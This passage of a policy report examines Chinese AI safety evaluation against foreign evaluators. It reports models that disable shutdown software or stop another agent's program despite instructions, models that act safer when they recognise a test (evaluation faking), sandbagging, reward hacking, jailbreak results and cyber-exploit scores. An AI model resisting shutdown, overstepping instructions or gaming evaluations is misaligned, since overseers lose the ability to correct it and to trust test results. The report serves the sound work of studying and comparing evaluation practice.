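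Nearly every model did well on harmful content and in the industry tests. Results were much worse for agents, science, robots, social behaviour and catastrophic risks. On catastrophic risks, the average rate of unsafe answers ranged from 12 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of the Chinese models, at 27 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a rate of 56 per cent.

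### Answers are a poor guide to behaviour

Each question on catastrophic risks describes a scenario, and the model responds in writing. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges whether the answer is unsafe. For self-replication, this shows whether a model writes that it would copy itself, but not whether it could, or whether it would if it had the tools. Fudan's experiments measured the ability directly but provided little evidence about tendencies.

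The agent tests come closer to behaviour. One of them measures whether a model obeys when a person interrupts a long task with a strong incentive to continue. The results look very different from the written answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers on loss of control and power-seeking | Failures when a person interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 7% | 100% |
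| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 93% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 82% |

GPT-5.2 appears to be one of the safest models in the written answers and Doubao one of the most dangerous, but the interruption test reverses their order. Tong and colleagues interpret GPT-5.2's result as dangerous "goal fixation". They do not discuss how it contrasts with the model's written answers, though this contrast is probably the most important thing in their data.

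A failure rate of exactly 100 per cent is also somewhat suspicious. The models may have ignored every interruption, or the test may have delivered the interruption in a form that some models did not treat as an order. The paper describes the test only briefly, so someone would need to read the logs before using the figure against any developer. The same column of percentages lists two other models at 0.11 and 0.09, which should probably be 11 and 9.

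Another of the agent tests has a more serious problem. To measure how well people could supervise a model on hard problems, the researchers used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with four possible answers each. They report "violation" rates of 74 to 79 per cent for 14 of the 21 models with a score. Random guessing would get 75 per cent of the answers wrong, and strong models do far better than that on GPQA, so the scores probably reflect a fault in the marking. The researchers nevertheless conclude that supervision "poses critical risks" and that better reasoning may hide subtle errors.

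Some of the broader conclusions also go beyond the data. Tong and colleagues write that most models scored high on loss of control and power-seeking, but in their table seven of the 22 gave unsafe answers more than half the time and nine less than 14 per cent of the time. They also write that such risks accelerate as models become more autonomous. But they didn't vary the models' autonomy in the catastrophic-risk questions, and newer models often did better. The rate of unsafe answers on power-seeking fell from 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 10 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 33 per cent for Kimi K2 to zero for Kimi K2.5, though it was 93 per cent for both of ByteDance's Doubao models.

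### Deception and jailbreaks

The same benchmark contains the Beijing institute's work on deception. Its 140 cases cover seven behaviours, including flattery, bluffing and sandbagging. Most models bluffed and used feints, which are moves meant to distract an opponent, at rates above 90 per cent. The researchers set up situations in which these tactics would help the model reach a goal. A model that bluffs in a contest, much as a human player would, may still be honest with its user.

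The sandbagging test has a clearer flaw, which is that models that sandbagged were following their operator's instructions, as in the Shanghai laboratory's test. The researchers told models that the user was on a free service and should get weaker performance as an incentive to pay, then counted worse performance as sandbagging. Such instructions are still a concern for customers, and a company could use the same method to hide its model's abilities from an inspector.

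For red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, Tong and colleagues used five ready-made jailbreaks from a public collection. On harmful content these made a large difference to some models and almost none to others:

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
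| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |

The test works well as a check for basic weaknesses. A model that fails it needs more work, but a good score is less informative because a determined attacker would try new jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers with the test's jailbreaks than without them, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful answers to science questions fell from 25 per cent to 2 per cent. The jailbreaks' well-known wording may have triggered the models' safeguards. Testers at the AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system they examined, although some took an expert much longer to find than others.

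DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long chains of reasoning, did much worse than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning takes up capacity that a model needs for safety. It is equally possible that DeepSeek gave Speciale less safety training. Kimi K2.5 also reasons well but did not have the same problem, so any such trade-off is avoidable.

### What happens when a model notices the test?

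Evaluation awareness could distort any of these results. In 2025, several of the Fudan researchers who had worked on self-replication began studying this problem after noticing that QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, sometimes recognized that it was being evaluated and then behaved more safely.

In *Evaluation Faking* (2025), Fan, Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models harmful requests under eight conditions. In the simplest, the models received no hint of a test. In another, the researchers told them that this was a formal evaluation, what it would measure and what the consequences might be. A separate model read the written reasoning in each answer and flagged any sign that the tested model had recognised the test. Its findings matched human judgement in 95 per cent of 400 sample cases.

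| Model | Safe answers with no hint | Recognised the test | Safe answers when told | Recognised the test when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 3% | 100% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 0% | 78% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 6% | 34% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 0% | 10% | 1% |

DeepSeek-V3 showed one of the largest effects. It appeared perfectly safe when told it was being tested, but an ordinary user with the same jailbreak would have got harmful answers nearly half the time. Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, however. DeepSeek-R1 usually recognised the test and still gave unsafe answers in two cases out of three.

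No model recognised the test in more than 12 per cent of cases without a hint. The dramatic results therefore come mainly from conditions in which the researchers told the models about the test or gave them strong clues. Telling a model that its safety is being tested is also close to asking it to be safe. The experiment is good evidence that knowing about a test can change a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how often the models of 2025 recognised tests on their own.

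The researchers also gave models a memory of their five most recent test questions. On average, this made them 2.3 times as likely to recognise the evaluation and raised their safety scores by 19 per cent. A memory of ordinary conversations had no such effect. An evaluator who runs many questions through an agent with a memory may therefore be teaching it to recognise tests.

Recognising the test may not explain the whole effect, though. With the memory of past tests, Llama 3.3's safe answers rose from 5 to 23 per cent, yet its reasoning never mentioned an evaluation. A run of harmful requests may make a model more likely to answer the next one safely. The model may also have recognised the test without mentioning it, which this method could not detect.

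Fan and colleagues found almost no effect in the smallest models and much stronger effects in many of the larger ones. They also report that reasoning models recognised tests more often than comparable models without reasoning. This finding is based on three pairs of models, and in the DeepSeek pair the model without reasoning reacted more strongly to the hints. The link with size is better supported, though it also varied between models.

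The paper is more careful about motives than the group's work on self-replication. It defines evaluation faking without reference to intentions, and suggests that a model may just have learned from its training data how people behave under observation. Intent makes little practical difference to an evaluator, because the score is misleading either way.

### Chinese models are catching up in test recognition

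In June 2026 Neo Research, which is based in Singapore and is not a Chinese institution, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels in a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, used a well-known test from Anthropic that puts models in fictional situations where something threatens their goals or their continued operation.

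Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent and Z.AI's GLM 5.1 scored 39, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The American model Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 per cent, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment, according to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

Press accounts differ on what the scores mean. The Next Web writes that Kimi recognised the test and adjusted its responses in most cases, whereas Chow defines evaluation awareness as recognition alone. This matters because DeepSeek-R1 in the Fudan study often recognised a test but still behaved unsafely. Anthropic's scenarios are also well known, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. A high score could therefore partly reflect familiarity with one test, and a model might be worse at recognising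 an unpublished test.

The June score of 17 per cent may already be too low for DeepSeek's newer models. The later version of V4 Pro that Concordia AI assessed often recognised Agentic-Misalignment, which is apparently the same Anthropic test.

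## How much do Chinese companies and the state test for catastrophic risks?

Developers can test a model before anyone else and, if the model is open-weight, only they can withhold it. Chinese developers publish very little about what they find. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6 per cent). For nine of those, the results were public by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

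### What the count can and cannot show

SemiAnalysis accepted results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals and dangerous abilities for a particular version of a model. Most of these have little to do with catastrophe. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian summary of the research, adds that only three of the nine launch documents covered cyberattack or biological abilities. Another 16 models got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349, and a warning that late is of little use for an open-weight model.

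SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. Another 13 belong neither to that group nor to the 31, possibly because their developers made general statements about safety without giving results.

The 3.6 per cent figure also makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The sample averages about 95 releases per company, and many of these must have been small models, minor revisions or systems from before 2023, when hardly anyone tested for catastrophic risks. Counting only each company's strongest models since 2024 would be fairer. But even among reasoning models, which are mostly recent and fairly capable, 93 per cent had no published results.

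Companies may also test without publishing the results, since a report that a model is good at hacking could alarm customers and foreign regulators. According to ChinAI (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". A company that found something alarming might therefore tell only officials.

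Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, illustrates how little outsiders can infer about a company's safety testing from a lack of publications. The AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI agents, records no published safety framework for the company. In October 2026 Moonshot released the results of an internal hacking test that compared two versions of its new model, so by then it had some ability to test for dangerous skills. The SemiAnalysis count is weak evidence of how much safety work Chinese companies do, though it is good evidence that they seldom let others check that work.

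### Z.AI found a dangerous skill and published the scores

The GLM-5.3 release in August 2026 gives the best view of a Chinese company's own testing. Z.AI said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

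Z.AI's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), the technical description that accompanies the weights, gives results for three cyber tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws in software. The other two measure how well it turns a flaw into a working attack, which is harder and more dangerous.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
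| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with six hours for each | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym by only about 11 of 1,507 tasks, with one attempt at each, so the three best models were practically level. On the attack tests, GLM-5.3 was still well behind the American models, although it did much better than its predecessor.

Z.AI set its model's reasoning effort to maximum, put no time limit on CyberGym and allowed up to 300 rounds of interaction for each ExploitBench task. By comparison, the Shanghai laboratory allowed 30 messages for each of its hacking puzzles in 2025. Z.AI also restricted which websites the agent could reach, so that it could not look up the answers. This is competent capability testing, and Z.AI had a commercial reason to do it well, because the card presents the cyber scores as achievements alongside the coding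 scores.

According to the card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. That training more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks it solved. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-resourced group could in principle have trained them in a similar way. A developer that tests only the model it is about to publish will miss this danger, which is why the open-weight framework calls for tests after hostile retraining.

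Z.AI writes that its model's cyber skill "developed faster than we expected". But the company must have expected some improvement, because Axios reports that it deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI may have expected the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities, but been surprised by how well it could exploit them.

The card describes the danger in some detail, but it contains no results from the two weeks of safety checks and so gives no evidence that the safeguards worked. It also has no results for biology, chemistry or loss of control. Two weeks was also a short time for defenders, because the volunteers who maintain open-source projects can take much longer to repair a serious flaw. Z.AI says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 such projects. The card's download counter has since shown about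 410,000 downloads in one month.

### Moonshot made its model worse at hacking

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's offensive cyber skills before publishing the weights. (Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been the subject of a joint British and American government test in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).)

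Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and from the practice environments in which it learned by trial and error. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The comparison is well designed because it separates the effect of the filtering from other changes since the last model.

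The effect was modest. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still did better than the previous Kimi. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out a good deal of hacking for itself, so there may be a limit to what filtering can achieve while those skills remain.

People who download the model can still train the missing skills back in, and GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can gain from further training. Moonshot's two scores are for the model before any such retraining, and they come from a private test that outsiders cannot repeat.

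The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. This goal resembles the marginal-risk test in the open-weight framework and has the same weakness, which is that the limit rises as existing models improve.

Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. About a week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and altering malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. It is unclear how far these rules would apply to ordinary open releases, and Concordia AI called them "not the end of open weight" in the headline of its October briefing. Still, Moonshot was about to publish a model worldwide, so it had a reason to show that it had made the model less useful for cyberattacks.

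### ByteDance and DeepSeek

ByteDance has reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Seed, its model-building arm, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. This is probably a smaller change than it sounds. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team formed in 2023, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

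None of these tasks is a test for dangerous abilities. Moonshot's filtering shows that data work can reduce risk, and a top-level department may have enough authority to delay a launch. But ByteDance's Doubao models did very badly on the Beijing institute's written questions about power-seeking, and the company has not yet shown that the new department will look for such problems.

DeepSeek has done more in public, though mostly through other people's work. It commissioned the risk assessment that Concordia AI published in November. Its own technical work includes methods for reducing reward hacking, which Concordia AI covered in October. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a good score without doing the task properly. These methods mainly make a product more reliable, but they are also relevant to loss of control, because an agent that cheats on a coding task may learn to get around other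 limits.

In October Fangcun AI, a newer Beijing testing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. It ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public interface and received no money, free computing power or private access from the company, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

The model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. Explicitly telling it to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent. In another task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere.

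The drop from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model was trying to finish its work and would usually obey a clear order. That is easier to fix than a persistent resistance to control, but few users would think to include such an order. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it may behave differently in everyday use.

Fangcun tested the model quickly, but too late to affect the launch. DeepSeek released the model on 17 October, and Fangcun finished testing on 25 October. By then the model had become the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, and had processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in a week.

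### What a public chatbot has to pass

This work is voluntary for developers, unlike the state's tests of public chatbots. A company generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

TC260's 2024 basic security requirements for generative AI services set out the testing method, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The 2024 requirements list 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable.

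Two further sets of questions test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second rule stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses any question about politics or history.

The 31 risks are almost entirely about content. None calls for testing whether the model can break into a network or correct a failed laboratory procedure. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* finds that a substantial part of the regulator's tests checks for agreement with the Communist Party's definition of safety. The final versions of China's first national AI security standards also focused on current harms, with little coverage of emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

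The questions a model has to refuse may well include some about weapons. But if both refuse, a model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent gets the same mark as one that can't answer chemistry questions. The first model could therefore pass the official test and still be dangerous if its weights are public.

The pass mark would also be too low for a catastrophic risk. If each new wording of a forbidden request had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 wordings would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). That may be tolerable for an offensive joke, but not for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people.

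The rules also apply at the wrong stage for some dangers. Antipov reports that SemiAnalysis concluded Chinese regulation mainly covers applications, content and the behaviour of agents, and leaves the training of frontier systems largely unregulated. Developers have no general duty to check a new model for dangerous abilities before using it internally.

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework gives catastrophic risks much more weight than the chatbot tests do. The committee has published a new version each September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The first version said that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second warned of a sudden leap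 in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

Version 2.0 also discussed in more depth the danger of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its remedies included keeping such material out of training data and giving operators emergency controls to halt a system, as Sheehan and Singer describe.

TC260's framework previously treated loss of control only as a prediction, but version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that refused to stop and disabled their shutdown scripts. It also mentions models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, and models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems. The framework says that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to interrupt a system and the validity of safety evaluations. It also describes tests in which advanced models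 completed simulated multi-step cyberattacks by themselves. In the preface, TC260 says that AI is showing signs of improving itself and asks whether its development could outrun human control.

The framework describes many of the problems that the Shanghai laboratory, Fudan and the Beijing institute have studied. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair every copy. For closed models, it says that outsiders find it hard to audit safety rules that a single company designs.

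The framework grades an AI system's risks by the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and calls for measures to match. These factors help a regulator decide how closely to watch a hospital's diagnostic tool or a popular assistant, but they are less suited to rare catastrophes. A biology model with a few hundred users would rank low on scale, although a single malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Its grade would depend heavily on how a reviewer judged its intelligence, and the framework sets no compulsory threshold for the most powerful models.

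A separate appendix covers agents, and the main text divides their risks into identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. For instance, an agent with excessive permissions might take actions that nobody approved, and an attacker could plant false information in its memory. The Shanghai laboratory's experiments on memory and malicious code test closely related weaknesses, so officials could borrow existing methods here. Regulators had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026, which call on developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour and say that users should keep the final decision.

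Chinese developers can choose whether to have outsiders assess their models, so a company that doesn't want to find out about risks, or doesn't want others to, can skip the assessment. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and include a role for evaluation bodies and security researchers in auditing open models. DeepSeek's agreement with Concordia AI fits this voluntary approach.

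Version 3.0 is guidance, not law, but parts of it could become more demanding. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. According to Concordia AI, risk grading was still one of the committee's six priorities in April 2026, which also included agents, guardrails and data protection. The list had no separate item for testing biological, chemical or cyberattack abilities.

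The state may also be slow to require testing. It plans for new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, which compulsory testing could delay. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to write new binding laws and uses the framework's annual updates to keep its influence. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, but such research is still some way from a legal duty to test.

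### Two benchmarks under one ministry

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has also started work on a safety benchmark. On 13 July 2026 one of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre said that existing frameworks were inadequate for safety governance and that industry needed a standard testing platform.

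The planned benchmark will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, matching the numbers in the 2024 requirements for chatbots, so the centre probably reused that list. The methods include stress tests, human oversight and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many altered inputs until something fails. These methods are meant to reduce hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks.

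Better jailbreak tests would help keep dangerous information from ordinary users, but the plan includes nothing else that would measure a model's ability to cause a catastrophe. The centre was still looking for partners in July, and no results are publicly known. Chinese benchmarks have not always lasted, either. Jeffrey Ding quoted an old saying, that everything has a beginning but few things have an end, when ChinAI checked on three of them in 2025.

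CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, had added frontier risks, including models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, to its own benchmark only five months before. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the expanded benchmark. They included the security of coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms. Its first-quarter results covered agents on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks.

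| Official programme | Do developers have to take part? | Coverage of catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for public chatbots | Yes | Very little, and only through refusals |
| CAICT's benchmark | No, companies register | Broad on paper, partial in the announced tests |
| The research centre's benchmark | Not yet settled | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| Framework 3.0 | No | Describes the risks but sets no compulsory test |

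CAICT's earlier work shows that a state tester can find serious problems in leading Chinese models. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI), rating two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one in the safest category. Concordia AI reports that a state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, later found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same body ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, which may partly explain why tests for it have been slow to appear.

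### Do these skills carry over?

Some skills from official testing are also useful in testing for catastrophic risks. A team that checks chatbots for forbidden content learns to write large sets of questions, mark thousands of answers consistently and try jailbreaks. Testing whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping with biological weapons requires the same skills. The main additions would be harder attacks and biologists to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

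A capability tester has to get past a model's refusals and then work for days to find the best it can do, whereas a content tester is satisfied when the model refuses. Years of compulsory content tests therefore give companies and institutes little practice at testing capabilities, and may even lead developers to treat refusals as proof of safety.

Cyber security is the most promising area for testing. CAICT, the emergency response centre and the police ministry's research institute already employ people who understand software flaws and can run attacks in isolated networks. The state also has a strong motive, since the minister of state security warned in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. These institutes could probably test a model's hacking skills to a high standard if they elicit them well, though they may have little interest in publishing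 the results.

Experience with the chatbot tests or the new benchmark is much less useful for biology, because it would not teach someone to run an uplift study or judge whether a model had solved a difficult laboratory problem. China has plenty of microbiologists, but official AI testing has not yet given many of them a reason to test models for biological risks. Its usefulness for loss of control falls somewhere in between. People who test agents already check permissions and unsafe actions, and could fairly easily add shutdown tests like Fangcun's, but they would also need ways to detect a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test.

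## How does Chinese testing compare with the leading foreign evaluators?

Three foreign organisations are the natural standard for comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Department of Commerce. METR is a non-profit that mainly measures how long a task an AI agent can complete by itself. All three have tested Chinese models, so some of their results, as well as their methods, can be compared with those of Chinese evaluators.

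Chinese evaluators are furthest behind in early access to models, long cyberattack exercises and biology experiments with human participants. They do much better at publishing their methods. One Chinese company's scores for AI models' hacking ability also closely match those from British and American government tests.

In the table below, "absent" means that the organisation, or researchers who looked into it, reported that it lacks the capacity. "No public evidence" is a weaker finding, because Chinese state institutes may keep some work secret.

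| Element of capacity | Leading foreign evaluators | Chinese evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, by agreement with companies | The state checks chatbots before launch, but for content. No public evidence of early access for a Chinese evaluator testing dangerous abilities |
| Elicitation | Large budgets, with some safeguards on closed models switched off | Tight limits in the Shanghai laboratory's tests, generous ones at Z.AI |
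| Long agent tasks | A network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours | Multi-stage attacks, but without human times for comparison |
| Uplift and laboratory studies in biology | Yes, at UK AISI | Thorough uplift studies absent in some areas at the Shanghai laboratory. No public evidence elsewhere |
| Classified expertise | UK AISI works with Britain's cyber security agency | No public evidence, though several state institutes have relevant skills |
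| Budget and staff | More than 30 technical researchers at UK AISI by May 2024 | Dedicated staff absent at CnAISDA in mid-2025. Little public evidence elsewhere |
| Publication and replication | Free tools and some data, but many private tasks | Detailed papers and public test sets, with some unexplained contradictions |

### Who sees a model before the public does?

In late 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. UK AISI has since tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to defeat the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably withdraw.

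The Chinese state has more power over domestic developers because it requires a security assessment of public chatbots. If the Cyberspace Administration added a capability evaluation to that assessment, Chinese testers would get early access to many leading models without relying on developers to volunteer it. But the assessment might not cover a company that only published model weights.

Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before its open release, which is the clearest Chinese example of such outside access. It is not known whether any of these partners was an established evaluator of catastrophic risks.

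Outside evaluators can also test a model between its hosted launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot could still change its plan. Fangcun AI's test of a DeepSeek model in October took about as long, so Chinese evaluators can work just as fast.

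Chinese researchers have less access to American models than CAISI does. For capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Chinese researchers generally have to use the public service, where a refusal can be mistaken for inability. This probably happened when GPT-5 gave the Shanghai laboratory empty attack plans. Chinese comparisons may therefore understate what American models can do and their lead over Chinese models.

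### How hard do the testers push?

The published limits on cyber and agent tests differ greatly. The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), and METR's come from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Test | Size | What the model gets for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai laboratory, CyBench (2025) | 40 puzzles | One attempt of up to 30 messages |
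| Shanghai laboratory, PACEbench (2026) | 32 environments | Five attempts with limited steps |
| Z.AI, ExploitGym (2026) | 869 tasks | Six hours |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks (2026) | 70 tasks | Five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" (2026) | One attack in 32 steps | Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens |
| METR, time horizons (2026) | Over 100 tasks | Six attempts with token and time limits |

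A tight token limit can change the order of the models as well as lower their scores. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. On average, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was at least as good as Claude Opus 4.6.

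Cost should not be a serious obstacle to such long runs. UK AISI estimates that one full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Building the network is harder, because experts have to design a long attack in which every step works. China's cyber security institutes probably have people who could do this, so a determined effort might close the gap fairly quickly.

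The British exercise is longer than the Shanghai laboratory's but less realistic in some ways. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. PACEbench includes up-to-date firewalls, and the Shanghai laboratory has also run experiments in which one agent attacks a system while another repairs it. An ideal test would combine the length of the British exercise with these defences.

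METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of its tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent, which was about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The time horizon gives policymakers a unit they can understand, which neither PACEbench nor Concordia AI's Risk Index does.

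METR's elicitation procedure is also a good one to copy. Its staff first choose an agent set-up and fix obvious faults using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model on a separate, larger set, so they can't tune the agent to the tasks that count. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

However, foreign evaluators' tests do not always show the full abilities of Chinese models. UK AISI writes that it made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' abilities and probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI needed a prompt from Z.AI to get GLM-5.2's best results in mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. A developer knows such details about its own model, and Chinese evaluators who use these models every day may know more of them than a foreign government does.

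When UK AISI evaluates safeguards, it measures how much effort experts need to find a jailbreak. For certain kinds of malicious request, that effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The Beijing institute used five ready-made jailbreaks, which cannot show such differences in effort. Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek with adaptive attacks are closer to UK AISI's approach.

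### Biology tests with people and laboratories

Chinese and leading foreign testing differ most in biology. UK AISI has run an uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is large even at the lower end.

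Odds are not the same as probability. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written a workable protocol, their odds of success would be one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 4.7 to four, or a success rate of about 54 per cent. The study measured only whether people could write the instructions, and carrying them out also takes practical skill.

UK AISI grades the protocols that models write on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. It checked the scale by having some protocols tried in a laboratory. It also has private sets of open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, with more than 280 questions in each. Human experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry.

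The Shanghai laboratory, Concordia AI and the Beijing institute have published nothing comparable on biology. The Shanghai laboratory has some experience of working with human participants from its 2025 persuasion tests, but a biology study would also need suitable laboratories and careful control of dangerous information.

UK AISI found that the best models were up to 90 per cent better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Concordia AI's 2025 results on a public troubleshooting benchmark are consistent with this finding. The Chinese benchmark results therefore seem directionally correct, but they provide much less information about how much the models would help a novice.

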